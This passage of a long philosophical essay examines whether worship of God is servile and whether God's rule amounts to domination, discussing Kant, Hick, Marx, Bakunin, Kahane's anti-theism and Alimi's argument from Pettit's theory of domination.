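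Adams describes a relation to God that no one could fairly call servile, but he concedes that perhaps no Christian has fully reached it. Children accept rules on authority, adults have blind spots, and all believers may sometimes have to obey somewhat blindly. Rachels's question comes up in exactly those cases, and theonomy does not answer it, since it requires only that the blindness not be permanent.

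A critic may also ask whether a person is free or merely content if God has changed her heart so that she loves what he loves. Adams himself writes that making us like what we have to do is not enough to make us free. He imagines someone bound by gratitude to arbitrary rules covering every detail of life, who would not be free even though she enjoyed following them. For Adams, the difference is that God's friend understands what she is doing and uses her own judgement, while a contented servant may do neither.

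### The binding of Isaac

Rachels thinks Abraham's readiness to sacrifice Isaac shows what worship requires, since Abraham puts God's command above his own judgement when this is hardest.

Kant thought Abraham should have refused to sacrifice Isaac. In a footnote to *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), he writes that Abraham should have answered the voice: "That I ought not to kill my good son is quite certain." Abraham should have added that he was not certain the speaker was God and never could be, even if the voice rang down from the visible heavens. The argument is about which of two beliefs deserves more confidence. A voice may come from a dream or an illness, but people know hardly anything better than that they should not kill their children. Nearly everyone today, including nearly every believer, would reason the same way about a neighbour who reported such a command.

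Quinn's first option, denying that the command is God's, gives the same result. So does Adams's later rule that people should infer that a command does not come from God if it seems abhorrently evil. But in Genesis the command does come from God, and Abraham is praised for obeying it. A believer who sides with Kant has to treat the story as a legend or find some other lesson in it. Rissler (2002), in *A psychological constraint on obedience to God's commands*, thinks the rule also fits badly with Adams's own theology, in which God is the standard of goodness and transcends human understanding. If God is that far beyond people, they should perhaps expect his goodness to look strange to them sometimes.

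Quinn's second option leads to the answer associated with Kierkegaard's *Fear and Trembling* (1843), that it would not have been wrong for Abraham to kill Isaac. On this reading Abraham may keep his autonomy, since he has concluded for himself that he must obey, but Isaac would have been killed. Quinn (2002), in *Obligation, divine commands and Abraham's dilemma*, argued that Adams had not shown Kant's answer to be better than Kierkegaard's.

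In a 1986 paper, Quinn considered the bleaker possibility that a person could be justified in believing she has conflicting religious and moral duties, neither of which overrides the other. According to Roberts, Quinn ended by saying that if he seemed to receive a command that created such a conflict, he would always conclude, unlike Abraham, that it was not divine. But he wondered whether this was only because he was a product of "an incredulous culture".

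In *What if God commanded something terrible?*, Morriston (2009) sorts the replies available to divine command theorists into three kinds. They can say that God's essential goodness rules out a terrible command, change the theory so that nobody would have to obey one, or accept that people would have to obey and appeal to God's transcendence. Only believers who give the third reply must sometimes set aside their own judgement of what is terrible.

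Theonomy makes the story of Abraham and Isaac even harder to interpret. Abraham cannot see the point of killing Isaac, so by the standard of John's Gospel he is acting as a slave. Yet the New Testament letter of James cites the offering of Isaac and then mentions that Abraham was called "the friend of God".

Rachels is right to object to a worshipper who would kill because a voice told him to, but wrong that every worshipper must be like that. Believers who treat an evil command as evidence that God did not give it can worship without giving up their moral autonomy, though this limits how much God can tell them. Keeping their own judgement does not free them from God's power, however, since Abraham would have been just as much at God's mercy if he had refused.

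### Kant on kneeling

Rachels took his epigraph from Kant, who wrote that to kneel or grovel on the ground is "contrary to human dignity", even when people do it to show reverence for heavenly things. The sentence comes from a discussion of servility in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Kant regarded servility as a breach of a duty people owe to themselves. His other examples include becoming another man's lackey, letting people trample on one's rights and running up debts one can't secure. He adds that a person who makes himself a worm cannot complain if people step on him.

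The epigraph leaves out why Kant objects to prostration. He thinks people who do it humble themselves before an idol of their own making rather than an ideal presented by their own reason. He does not object to humility as such. On his account, people feel humble when they compare themselves with the moral law, but also exalted, because the law comes from their own reason. He thinks they lose their dignity when they flatter a great lord they have imagined in the likeness of human lords.

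This objection is weaker against some forms of worship than others. A Muslim who says the five daily prayers puts her forehead to the ground thirty-four times a day, but her religion forbids images of God, and her prostration can also express the belief that no human being deserves it. Kant could reply that a mental picture is still an idol, and some worshippers probably do picture God as a king who enjoys being bowed to. But the fault lies in how they think of God, and another person could make the same gesture without it. Kant's text therefore gives Rachels little support, because a God whom reason recognises as perfectly good might be the ideal before which Kant allows people to be humble.

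### If God stood in plain sight

Kant's other argument is that if people had certain knowledge of God, most would obey the moral law out of fear. Near the end of the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he asks why nature has given people so little knowledge of God, whom he thought they could believe in on moral grounds but could not prove to exist. If they had that knowledge, he writes, "God and eternity with their awful majesty would stand unceasingly before our eyes." People would avoid breaking the moral law, but most would obey from fear, a few from hope and none from duty. Because Kant thinks only actions done from duty have moral worth, human conduct would have none. It would be like a puppet show, in which the figures make all the right gestures but have no life in them.

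When a police car joins a motorway, everyone slows down and nobody can tell the careful drivers from the frightened ones, but the careful drivers are still careful. Adams describes braking for pedestrians at a crossing while believing that neither God nor anyone else would punish him for driving on. He hopes that he would want to stop just as much, and would still think he had to. If such a driver suddenly saw God beside the road, he would gain a further motive without losing those he had. Kant was therefore too quick to say that nobody would act from duty in plain view of God. His point about how people become good is stronger. He says that reason has no need to build up the strength to resist temptation when an outside incentive is always at hand, so someone who grew up with God in plain view might never develop the motives Adams describes.

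Murphy questions Kant's assumption about fear, arguing that someone may obey God without being afraid because she regards God's command as the best moral reason there is. He also says it is not obvious that "the fear of God" means anything like "the fear of Hitler". Adams adds that, on the Christian understanding of grace, faith frees people from the fear that God will hate them when they do wrong, and that if God's majesty were in plain view, his mercy might be too.

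John Hick, an English philosopher of religion, kept Kant's conclusion but gave a different reason for it. In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966) he argued that God set human beings at an "epistemic distance", a distance in knowledge rather than space. They live in a world that can look as if there were no God, so they can come to know him freely instead of having the knowledge forced on them. Hick thought that creatures made in the direct presence of an infinite being would be overwhelmed and have no independence from which to respond. His argument does not rely on punishment, as he believed that God would eventually save everyone.

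Michael Murray, an American philosopher, addresses the threat of divine punishment in "Coercion and the Hiddenness of God" (1993). Someone who hands over his wallet at gunpoint deserves no credit for generosity. Murray argues that how far a threat coerces depends on its strength, its imminence, and how reckless the threatened person is. Strength is how bad the harm would be. Imminence covers how probable the harm is, how soon it will come, and how clearly the person is aware of it. Hell, as Christians have traditionally described it, is as bad as any harm could be and is sure to follow for the unrepentant. But God can still adjust how clearly people are aware of it. Murray argues that by staying out of plain view, God weakens the threat enough for people to choose between right and wrong for themselves.

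### Believers who feel sure

The main objection to Kant, Hick and Murray is that many people are already certain that God exists and still seem free. They keep some of his commandments and break others, and they agonise over temptation much as atheists do. J. L. Schellenberg, a philosopher who thinks God's hiddenness is evidence that there is no God, made this point in *Divine Hiddenness and Human Reason* (1993). People can deceive themselves, put off repentance or rely on God's forgiveness, so they could still do wrong even if they had strong evidence for God. In the Bible, for example, Moses tells the terrified Israelites after the thunder at Sinai that God has come to put the fear of God in them so that they will not sin, but within weeks they are worshipping a golden calf.

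Defenders can reply that being sure of a threat is different from seeing it. Most smokers are sure that cigarettes cause cancer, but few smoke in front of a relative who is dying of it. A convinced believer is usually like the smoker on an ordinary day. Judgement seems far off and she seldom thinks about it, so in Murray's terms the threat is not very imminent. Kant was imagining a majesty that never leaves people's sight, but the Israelites heard the thunder only briefly, and they made the calf after it had stopped and Moses had been gone for weeks.

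On this reply, an overwhelming vision of God would still threaten people's freedom, but it is harder to maintain that God must hide as much as he does. If convinced believers are free, God could let everyone be as convinced as they are without coercing anybody. Yet many people who would like to believe in him find that they cannot. Murray can answer that people differ in how much certainty they can bear before fear controls their choices. That may be true, but some of those who long to believe and can't are not obviously more timid than believers.

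Kant's argument also has limited bearing on standing. A hidden God lets people act from better motives than fear, but he has as much power over them as he would if they could see it. On Pettit's account, someone can be dominated by a power she knows nothing about, so hiddenness may keep believers from cringing without making them any less subject to God. A superintelligence that ran people's affairs would presumably be in plain view, so people would lack even this protection.

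## Whether being made and ruled by God lowers human life

Rachels's argument concerns people who worship. It does not apply to a woman who never prays and follows only her own conscience, but if God exists, he still made her and rules her. Some critics think this degrades her, whatever her attitude to it.

### Marx: living by another's grace

In notes that he drafted in his mid-twenties and never published, Marx, in *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*, writes that a being stands on its own feet only when it owes its existence to itself. A man who lives by the grace of another regards himself as dependent, and he lives completely by another's grace if the other also created his life. In steps:

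1. A being is independent only if it owes its existence to itself.
2. If God made people and keeps them alive, they owe their existence to him.
3. So if God made people, they are not independent.

Aquinas could accept all of this, since he thought no creature could keep itself in existence. To make it a complaint, Marx has to assume that such dependence is beneath a person, and he gives little reason to think so. He says only that the man "regards himself as" dependent, which a person can do without shame.

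The first step also implies that everyone who has had parents is a dependant. Marx raises this point himself, crediting it to Aristotle, and answers that human beings come from other human beings, so "man" produces himself. He adds that for a socialist, the whole of history is the creation of man through human labour. This may make the species independent, but the individual still owes her life to two people she did not choose. If that does not lower her, Marx needs another reason to think that owing her life to God would.

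Marx's phrase "by the grace of another" suggests a difference between depending on God and depending on parents. A grown woman's parents cannot take back the life they gave her, whereas Aquinas's God is free to stop sustaining what he made. Marx therefore has a better complaint about being at God's mercy than about having been made by him.

In this passage he is explaining why people find it so hard to give up the idea of creation, and he may not have meant it as an argument against God. He says this is because the alternative "contradicts everything tangible in practical life". Presumably he means that people who depend on a landowner or an employer for their living find it natural to think that they owe their lives to somebody too.

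### Bakunin: a master, however liberal

The Russian anarchist Bakunin argues in *God and the State*, written in 1871, that "if God is, man is a slave." He holds that man can and must be free, and concludes that God does not exist.

Bakunin's conclusion does not follow if "must be free" means "ought to be free". People ought to be free of malaria, but malaria still exists. If he means that people are in fact free in a way that rules out having a divine master, he has assumed what he set out to prove. His premises do support a preference that there be no God. He states this preference on the same page by reversing Voltaire's remark that if God did not exist, people would have to invent him. Bakunin says that if God really existed, it would be necessary to abolish him.

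Bakunin thinks God would enslave people because God would be an absolute master, and a master is still a master "however liberal he may desire to show himself". But he finds no humiliation in being unable to disobey the laws of nature, because slavery requires "an external master" and these laws are not outside us. We live, breathe, think and wish only through them. So Bakunin is assuming that God is outside people in the way that a plantation owner is outside his slaves. Aquinas and Rahner deny this, and what they say about God is close to what Bakunin says about natural laws.

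However, a believer can use only part of this exception, because a law of nature has no will. Bakunin defines liberty as obeying natural laws because one has recognised them oneself, not because any will, "divine or human", has imposed them. Even a God who works within people, as the source of their powers, has decided how things would be and could have decided otherwise.

Bakunin also imagines rule by an academy of the most illustrious scientists, inspired only by love of truth, whose laws agree perfectly with the latest discoveries. He calls this a monstrosity for three reasons. Human science is always imperfect, so the academy would force life into the wrong shape. Power would corrupt its members. And people would obey laws that they revered without understanding, which would make "a society, not of men, but of brutes". Only the third objection applies to a perfect God, who is neither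 ignorant nor corruptible. Aquinas would reply that people, including those who never think of God, follow much of God's law simply by using their reason. That is a fair answer for murder and theft, which anyone can see are wrong, but a weaker one for commands whose point nobody can see.

Bakunin also claims that God's slaves must become slaves of church and state, since somebody has to announce what God has revealed. David Walker's *Appeal* shows that this is not inevitable, because it argues that people belong to God and therefore to no one else.

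### Being made for something

In his 1957 lecture *The Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Kurt Baier addressed a different worry, that science had taken the purpose out of human life. He answered that "purpose" has two senses. A person has purposes when she acts to achieve something, and science does not take these away. A thing has a purpose when somebody made it or keeps it for some use, like a corkscrew or a guard dog. If nobody created human beings, they lack only this second kind of purpose, and Baier thought they were better off without it. He argued that asking a uniformed man at a garden party what he is for insults him, because it treats him as a gadget or a slave. On Baier's reading of Christianity, God regards everybody this way.

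Many theists value what Baier objects to. The philosophy of religion paper *Is the desire for life rational* describes one view on which life is meaningful as long as human beings exist to fulfil an objective purpose, regardless of what they want.

Robert Nozick, a Harvard philosopher, doubted that every such purpose would give life the meaning people hope for. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he supposes that human beings exist to provide food for important travellers passing through the galaxy. Human beings would then have an objective purpose, and the travellers might matter a great deal, but this is not the kind of meaning people hope life has. The fact that these people would not otherwise have existed does not justify using them this way either. Nozick had argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a person, once he exists, has claims even against those who made him in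 order to violate those claims.

The usual Christian reply is that God's purpose for people is their own good. Christianity Today's *Is Man's Purpose an Enigma?* finds the best statement of this in the Westminster Shorter Catechism, a seventeenth-century Protestant text that says man's chief end is to glorify God "and to enjoy him forever". Parents who have a child because they want someone to love, and want her to have a good life, have a purpose in mind, but they are not using her as a tool, as they would be if they had her because they needed help on the farm. Baier's argument works only if having a purpose for someone always means using her for an end that is not her own.

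But a creator could make his creatures enjoy being used. Suppose that Nozick's edible people longed for the travellers to arrive and were happy to be eaten. Their purpose would now include their enjoyment, and most people would think this made things worse. So it is not enough that a creature likes its purpose. The creator must give it that purpose for the creature's own good, and not use that good as a means to some other end. A God who needs nothing meets this condition more easily than any human parent, who might, for example, want a child to work on the farm.

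The first half of the catechism's answer is harder to defend, because if God made people for his own glory, he seems to have had a use for them after all. Irenaeus, a second-century bishop, suggested a solution when he wrote that the glory of God is a living human being. On this view, God gains no glory from people apart from their being fully alive.

A purpose can also be imposed on someone for her own good. A mother who decides before her daughter is born that the girl will be a doctor, purely for the girl's sake, isn't using her, but the daughter can fairly complain if she would rather be a carpenter. The theist can answer that nobody chooses what is good for human beings. People never chose to need friends, and loneliness harms them whatever they think about it. If people need God in the same way, he doesn't impose this good on them any more than nature imposes friendship. This is a reasonable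 answer to Baier, but it assumes that people cannot fully flourish without God, and an atheist who agrees about friends has no reason to accept that.

### Hoping that there is no God

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel is an atheist who hopes he is right. "I don't want the universe to be like that," he wrote in *The Last Word* (1997). He offered this as a confession, not an argument, because he suspected that fear of cosmic authority distorts many unbelievers' judgement, including his own. In *On Preferring God's Non-Existence*, Kraay and Dragos (2013) group him with the journalist and polemicist Christopher Hitchens, who asked who could wish for a "permanent, unalterable celestial despotism" that watches people constantly and owns them even after death.

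Guy Kahane, an Oxford philosopher, developed Nagel's hope that there is no God into a position he calls anti-theism. In *Should We Want God to Exist?*, Kahane (2011) asks whether it would be good if a perfectly good God existed. He separates anti-theism from the argument from evil and from any denial that God is good. Luck and a co-author (2012) further defend Nagel's hope in *Should We Want God Not to Exist?*.

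The answer depends on whether we are judging in one respect or overall, and whether we are judging impersonally or from one person's point of view. Suppose a town builds a hospital where its park used to be. The town is worse off in one respect, because it has lost its trees, but better off overall. That is an impersonal judgement about the town as a whole. A man who is never ill, and whose house the builders knocked down, may be worse off overall. He has a personal reason to wish the town had not built the hospital, even if he agrees that it is a good thing.

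Kahane argues that God's existence would make the world worse in certain respects and some people's lives worse overall. If God exists, everyone is subordinate to a moral superior and has a part in his plan. No thought is entirely private, and nobody is ever truly alone. People may never fully understand the universe, and they are not "equal members of a kingdom of ends that has no ruler". Kant used "kingdom of ends" for a community of rational beings who make the moral law together, although his kingdom did have a head. Kahane thinks these are real losses even for people who do not mind them.

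Kraay and Dragos consider the losses one at a time. They doubt that anyone could be completely independent in a godless world either, because human beings would still owe their existence to something, a point that also counted against Marx. They note that privacy protects secret cruelty as well as secret kindness. They also point out that the existence of a perfect creator does not by itself imply that people are subject to his commands, so an objection to being ruled is an objection to a further doctrine. Most believers hold that doctrine, however, so this point narrows Kahane's target only slightly.

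On subordination, they reply that being under somebody's authority is not always bad, since citizens are properly subject to the law and children to their parents. Parents are a poor comparison. A mother may read her six-year-old's letters, but she has to stop when the child grows up, and her authority is justified partly because it prepares the child to do without it, whereas God's authority over people never ends. The law is a better comparison, but citizens of a free country can change their laws.

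### A judo move and its limits

Kraay and Dragos also have a general argument, which they call a philosophical judo move. Most philosophers think a perfectly good and all-powerful God would permit an evil only for the sake of an important good he could not otherwise secure, or to prevent a serious evil. If the loss of privacy is an evil, God would permit it only for such a reason. However bad the anti-theist shows the losses to be, God's reasons for allowing them must be correspondingly good, so his existence cannot make the world far worse overall.

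Kahane, in *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?*, replies that this compares the wrong worlds. God does not permit people's lack of privacy in the way that he permits an earthquake. He cannot help knowing everything, so he could have prevented the loss only by not creating people. Kahane illustrates the point with invented amounts of value:

| | People exist | People do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | 10 | 5 |
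| God does not exist | 14 | 1 |

God does right to create people, because a world with them is better than a world without them. Things would be better still if people existed without him, but he can't bring that about. Similarly, a couple may have a child although they know that asthma runs in the family. The fact that one can imagine the same child being born to healthier parents is no objection to their decision.

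The figures show only that anti-theism is consistent. Nobody has shown that 14 is the right value for a godless world with people in it, and Kahane concedes that the impersonal case for God is promising, since God would have immense value himself and would allow no pointless evil, though he suspects that the advantage is smaller than it looks. In *If There Is a Hole, It Is Not God Shaped*, Kahane (2018) adds that people could have an afterlife and cosmic justice without God, and that the most desirable possible worlds are therefore godless. Miksa, in *Becoming Perfect and Other Axiological Advantages of Theism*, answers that some goods are available only if God exists, such as sharing in the divine nature and an intimate relationship with a perfect being.

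Even if the judo move worked, it would not settle whether life under God is demeaning. The kind master's slave may be better off overall than a starving free man, but he is still a slave. Similarly, God's existence could be excellent for people on balance and still lower their standing. Kahane suggests that a subservient status might even be bad enough to outweigh any amount of other goods. It would also last forever and spoil the happiness of heaven, whereas torture on earth ends. Few people seem to value status so highly in ordinary life, since they take orders at work for a better wage, although they can usually resign.

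### Lives that God's existence would spoil

Kahane's personal argument draws on Bernard Williams, an English philosopher who objected that utilitarianism can require people to give up the projects that make their lives worth living. Kahane thinks God's existence might do the same to some of us. If a person's striving for independence and privacy is part of who she is, God's existence could rob her life "of meaning". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism* calls this the most promising argument for anti-theism.

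Suppose a woman leaves a controlling family at eighteen and builds her life around answering to nobody. At sixty she learns that God exists, and that someone with the right to command her has known her every thought. Kraay and Dragos would reply that few people have only one project, and that failing at one does not make a life meaningless. Thomas Hobbes, for example, spent years attempting an impossible mathematical proof. Kraay and Dragos also imagine a "Schmobbes" who did nothing else, and suggest that he might still have led a rich and fulfilling life.

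This seems right about Hobbes, but the woman's case is worse, because she has lost something she thought she had already achieved. She is still free, though, of her family and every other human who wanted to run her life. Walker would say this is the freedom that mattered, and that God's claim on her makes it more secure. Whether she could agree would depend on how much she had wanted to be free of her relatives and how much to have no superior at all.

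Some philosophers add that God would compensate each person who suffers this loss. Kahane answers that, on a common view of harm, God has not harmed the woman by creating her so long as her life is worth living, so God does not owe her compensation for the fact that she would have been happier in a godless world. This defends God against the charge of wronging her, but it also leaves her free to regret that he exists. However, if Nozick is right that people have claims against those who made them, a God who created her to have someone to command could not justify himself merely by pointing out that her life is worth living.

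Kahane thinks the personal question is wide open, except for people who suffer the worst and apparently most pointless evils. A comfortable philosopher may reasonably care most about privacy, while someone dying in a prison camp has far more to gain if God exists.

Lougheed (2020) defends at book length the view that God's existence would make the world worse in certain respects, and discusses dignity among other values. Ballard (2024), in *The Threat of Anti-Theism*, argues that believers cannot accept anti-theism and carry on as before. On Ballard's reading, the Bible treats joyful devotion to God as the fitting response for everybody, but it would not be fitting for someone whose life God's existence made worse overall. So if anti-theism is true, the theism of most practising believers is false. Jackson, in *Anti-Theists cannot have Theistic Faith*, concludes, with some caveats, that a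 person who thinks God's existence would be a bad thing cannot have faith in him. Ballard also thinks that some losses, even in only certain respects, would make loving worship irrational, so a believer cannot always answer anti-theism by admitting a loss and saying that God is worth it.

Ballard (2025), in *Our lives go better in a world created by God*, argues the direct opposite of Marx's complaint. On this view, God would give the world value partly by being its creator and sustainer, and this would greatly improve people's prospects of a meaningful life. People do value a table more because their grandfather made it, but they value it as somebody's handiwork. Baier thought it insulting to regard a person that way, and the owner of even a treasured table still decides where it goes.

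## Whether a good God still dominates

In the Book of Job, God praises Job as blameless and upright, then allows Satan to ruin him to see whether he will stay pious. Job loses his ten children, his wealth and his health, and nobody tells him about the wager. His friends assume that God is punishing him. In chapter 9, Job replies that if so, he has had no fair trial. "I must appeal to my accuser for my right," he says, because his accuser is also his judge. No one can summon God to court, and there is no higher judge to hear an appeal.

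Toni Alimi's *Divine domination* (*Religious Studies*, 2025) starts from this complaint. Alimi argues that the God of classical theism dominates human beings, and that their relationship with him is therefore unjust. He thinks Job noticed this problem as well as the one people usually read the book for, which is why the innocent suffer. On Alimi's view, the problem of domination would remain even if God had never hurt anybody.

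### Job's case

Courts keep prosecutors and judges apart because a prosecutor takes the accuser's side and would have far too much power over the accused if he also decided the verdict. Someone facing a court that combined the two roles could still try to run away or fight. Job can do neither, because God is everywhere and no one has ever fought him and won.

Alimi suggests that God's goodness may make Job's position worse. If Job believes that God is incapable of injustice, he cannot in good conscience accuse God of it, and so loses almost the only form of resistance he has. Nobody looks innocent next to a perfectly good being, so Job's claim to be innocent sounds absurd. And if only the innocent may complain, Job may lose the right to complain by complaining, since his friends treat the complaint itself as a sin. This is one way to understand Job's remark that his own mouth would condemn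 him, though many scholars take him to mean that God is determined to convict him whatever the facts are.

Outside the courtroom, the argument is short:

1. God's relationship with human beings is one of domination.
2. Relationships of domination are unjust.
3. So God's relationship with human beings is unjust.

Alimi does not argue at length that domination is unjust. Nearly everyone who writes about domination regards slavery as the clearest example and thinks slavery is unjust because the master dominates the slave. Alimi therefore only needs to show that God's rule has the features that make slavery a case of domination.

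### Applying Pettit's tests to God

God easily meets Pettit's definition of a dominator. He can interfere in any choice because he is all-powerful, and he answers to nobody because he is sovereign. This is so even if he interferes only for people's good, because the kind master does the same and still dominates.

Alimi looks for each of the signs of domination that Pettit describes. One is that dominated people cannot effectively contest what the stronger party does, as Job found. Another is that the people involved usually know who is the master. God repeatedly calls Job his slave, and Jews, Christians and Muslims have long called themselves God's slaves. Alimi thinks worshippers should know better than anyone what their relationship with God is like. That is reasonable, but the same worshippers call being God's slave an honour, and it is odd to trust them that they are slaves while ignoring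 what they think of it. Alimi could reply that a kind master's slave might also feel honoured.

For the eyeball test, Alimi quotes a sermon in which Augustine describes Adam as "the human race under the whip" and tells his congregation to cry out for mercy to the hand that beats them. In *I Won't Ask to Speak With God*, Tonstad (2013) draws attention to another example, Elihu in the Book of Job, a young man who is angry with Job for defending himself. Elihu says he will not ask to speak with God: "why should I give him a chance to destroy me?" By Pettit's standard, Elihu fails the test because he has good reason to be afraid.

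Weaker parties can sometimes escape a master or limit his power. Tens of thousands of Americans escaped slavery on the Underground Railroad, slaves in Haiti overthrew their masters, and reformers in Britain changed the law. People cannot escape God, since he rules everywhere, and they cannot overthrow him or appeal to anyone above him. Alimi quotes the philosopher Peter Geach, who wrote that "no creature can compete with God in power, even unsuccessfully".

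### The foundling and the unchecked parent

Believers call themselves God's children as well as his slaves, and small children are better off when they cannot overrule their parents, for example by refusing vaccinations. Alimi answers that a relationship can benefit someone and still be unjust. He imagines a Southerner before the Civil War who finds an abandoned black child in the woods and brings her into his household as a slave. He feeds and shelters her and treats her as gently as he can. Every other master would be crueller, and if he freed her or smuggled her north, someone might capture and enslave her again. This may be the best life she can hope for, but her slavery is still unjust.

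The example is a good answer to anyone who defends God's rule only by its benefits. It is less convincing as a parallel to that rule. The foundling's options are bad only because other people have built a society that enslaves children like her. In a decent society, the man could adopt her. No such injustice explains why people cannot live outside God's power.

Someone might say instead that parental power is harmless in itself, so God's could be too, but Alimi denies that it is harmless. In Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, Alphonso repeatedly rapes his stepdaughter Celie and then sells her as a child bride, and he can do so because no one has the power to stop him. People who think parents' power is innocent may be taking for granted the laws and customs that restrain parents in most societies. The political philosopher Thom Brooks argued in 2024 that parents do not dominate their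 children if laws made by free and equal citizens control how they treat them. Alimi accepts that this may be right, but citizens cannot pass laws that control God, even if they all act together.

Alimi then asks what would follow if nothing could ever restrain parents. Having children would be at best "morally tragic", he thinks, meaning that it might be right on balance but would still do the children an injustice. Anyone who believed that it is wrong to bring about an injustice, whatever the benefits, would have to stop having children. Alimi thinks the same is true of creation. Nobody could restrain God, so God could avoid dominating human beings only by not making any.

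This part of the argument is hard to accept. The foundling has a good complaint because she could have lived as a free woman. If Alimi is right, no human being could have lived free of God's domination, because the only alternative was not to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would make little sense to call domination among human beings an injustice if it were an inevitable part of life. Alimi can reply that God could have avoided dominating people, even though people can't avoid being dominated. But it would be a very unusual injustice if its victims could have escaped it only by never being born, and some people will doubt that it is an injustice at all.

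### Why sceptical theism makes things worse

The obvious reply to Alimi is that God, unlike even the kindest human master, could never turn cruel. If God is necessarily benevolent, he will never interfere arbitrarily with people against their interests, so being in his power puts them at no risk.

Alimi accepts for the sake of argument that God is perfectly benevolent but denies that this removes the risk. He imagines living with his two small children, Jack and Diane, in a place without laws. Both children need something that is scarce and can't be shared, and Diane, who is stronger, grabs it. He could take it from her and give it to Jack, against her interests, and still be benevolent to her. A benevolent God with many people to consider might also sacrifice one person's interests to help another. Theologians who explain suffering as necessary for some greater good already believe that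 God does this.

Sceptical theism adds to the risk. Sceptical theists hold that God's reasons are beyond human understanding, so the fact that people can see no good reason for some evil is not evidence that God has none. In the same way, a beginner who can't see why a grandmaster gave up her queen shouldn't assume that she blundered. God's speech to Job from the whirlwind suggests a similar view. This reply to the argument from evil has a good deal of force, but the more past evils it can excuse, the fewer future evils anyone can rule out. Job has to live with what God decides, and if he can't understand God's reasons, knowing that God is good doesn't tell him whether his next child will live.

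The New Testament letter of James therefore advises merchants who are planning a year's business in another town to add "If the Lord wishes", since they do not know what tomorrow will bring. Alimi thinks such uncertainty gives people reason to flatter and placate God, which is why pious behaviour so often resembles servility. The uncertainty also encourages believers to spend time trying to guess God's plans, which must be frustrating if his reasons are unknowable.

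### Greatness and justice

Scientists infect laboratory rats with diseases, shock them and isolate them. Some people think this is permissible because humans rank so far above rats. God ranks much further above humans than humans rank above rats, so perhaps he may do to people what no person may do to another. Job's friend Bildad hints at this when he compares humans to maggots and worms.

Alimi replies with an example adapted from H. G. Wells's novel *The Time Machine*. In his version, human beings have evolved into two species a million years from now. The Eloi are beautiful, intelligent and gentle, while the Morlocks are ugly, stupid and vicious. But the Morlocks can tell when someone mistreats or dominates them, and they can complain about it. Alimi thinks it would still be unjust for the Eloi to enslave them, and concludes that a superior being's greatness does not entitle it to be anyone's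 master.

A classical theist could also reply that God is perfectly just, so his relationship with people must be just, and something must be wrong with Alimi's premises. Alimi says that anyone who argues this way and remains a classical theist has to give up the claim that domination is inherently unjust. But then slavery, in so far as it is a form of domination, is not inherently unjust either, which Alimi considers a hard conclusion to accept.

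### Permission to complain

Many believers think that God allows them to protest. Teresa of Ávila, a sixteenth-century Spanish saint, is said to have complained to God after a mishap. When he told her that this was how he treated his friends, she answered that it was no wonder he had so few. Marilyn McCord Adams, an American philosopher and Episcopal priest, thought that God's position as sovereign tempts people to flatter him, but that the story of Job shows he leaves them room to challenge him and even to blaspheme. She wrote that in the face of horrendous suffering "blasphemy is inevitable". The text gives her some support, since God says at the end that Job, unlike his friends, has spoken rightly of him.

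John Roth, an American philosopher who has written extensively about the Holocaust, went further in "A Theodicy of Protest", his essay in *Encountering Evil*, a debate on the problem of evil (Roth, Hick and colleagues, 1981). Roth accepts that God is master but thinks people may put him on trial for the injustices he allows. Stephen Davis, another contributor, objected that Roth had given up God's perfect goodness. Alimi has a similar worry about Job, because a person who sincerely accuses God of injustice must believe that God could have acted better.

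Like Levenson, other writers think that protest depends on trusting God. *John K. Roth, the Psalms of Lament, and the Place of Theological Reflection on the Problem of Suffering* (2003) argues against Roth that the biblical psalms protest at evil and at God's delay while affirming his power and goodness. *The Suffering of Innocents, Martin Buber, and a Covenantal Reading of the Book of Job* (2025) makes a similar point about Job, who keeps demanding a conversation that would be pointless with an irrational or malevolent God. On this view, Job can protest with a clear conscience as long as he appeals to God's justice rather than denying it. Alimi's claim that God's goodness silences the conscientious believer seems too strong, since the believer may think that God will act justly but has not finished doing so.

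Alimi's answer is simpler. He says that blasphemy and protest do not block anything. Job signs his complaint and demands that the Almighty answer him. Morriston's *God's Answer to Job* (1996) quotes this demand beside the start of God's reply, where God asks where Job was when he laid the foundations of the earth. God does reply, but Job cannot make him answer the complaint.

### A ruler who cannot do wrong

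Alimi replies to the appeal to God's goodness by arguing that a benevolent God might still act against someone's interests. A critic can object that he has not considered the sense in which God cannot do wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom*, most philosophers who now write about the subject think that God can be free without always being able to do otherwise. One of their main reasons is that a necessarily existing, essentially perfect God could not possibly do anything less than perfect. A man who dislikes violence could still hit his neighbour, but such a God could not do wrong in any possible circumstances.

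Pettit's theory leaves some room for this objection. He usually insists that only outside checks can reduce domination, but he allows that an inner obstacle can do so if it disables the powerful person, as a deep-seated neurosis might. For example, a master whose horror of giving orders left him unable to give any would have lost much of his power. If a neurosis can reduce domination, a nature that makes wrongdoing impossible ought to reduce it too.

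But God's goodness makes only wrong actions impossible for him. If classical theists are right, God was perfectly good when he let Job lose his children, so letting someone lose her children is not always wrong for God. Aquinas held that God could annihilate any creature without being less good. So Job can be certain that God will not wrong him, but not that his family, property or life is safe. Pettit's definition of domination concerns uncontrolled interference, whether or not it is unjust.

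A believer can narrow the gap by holding that God never lets anyone end up worse off. Marilyn Adams argued in *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God* (1999) that to be good to a person, God must ensure that her suffering does not ruin the value of her own life, as well as making the world good as a whole. If so, God would never sacrifice Diane to help Jack, though he might let her suffer on the way to a good life.

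Even a God whose nature guaranteed that he acted rightly would leave people without any control. Wes Morriston imagines Bonnie Chance, who comes into existence by pure accident with a nature that lets her choose only what reason and morality require. He uses her to argue that God would not be free if his nature determined his actions. Suppose she were also an all-powerful queen who always knew the facts. Her subjects would have no injustice to fear, but they would have no say in what she did and no way to get one.

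People who object to domination because of what the strong might do should have no complaint about Bonnie, but people who think everyone should have some control over how others treat them still have one. Philosophers of religion often count freedom from outside control as part of God's perfection. Robert Lehe, for instance, describes a profound kind of freedom as being "determined by nothing and subject to no authority beyond oneself". He means this as praise, but it also fits Pettit's description of a master.

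### Beings who are not equals

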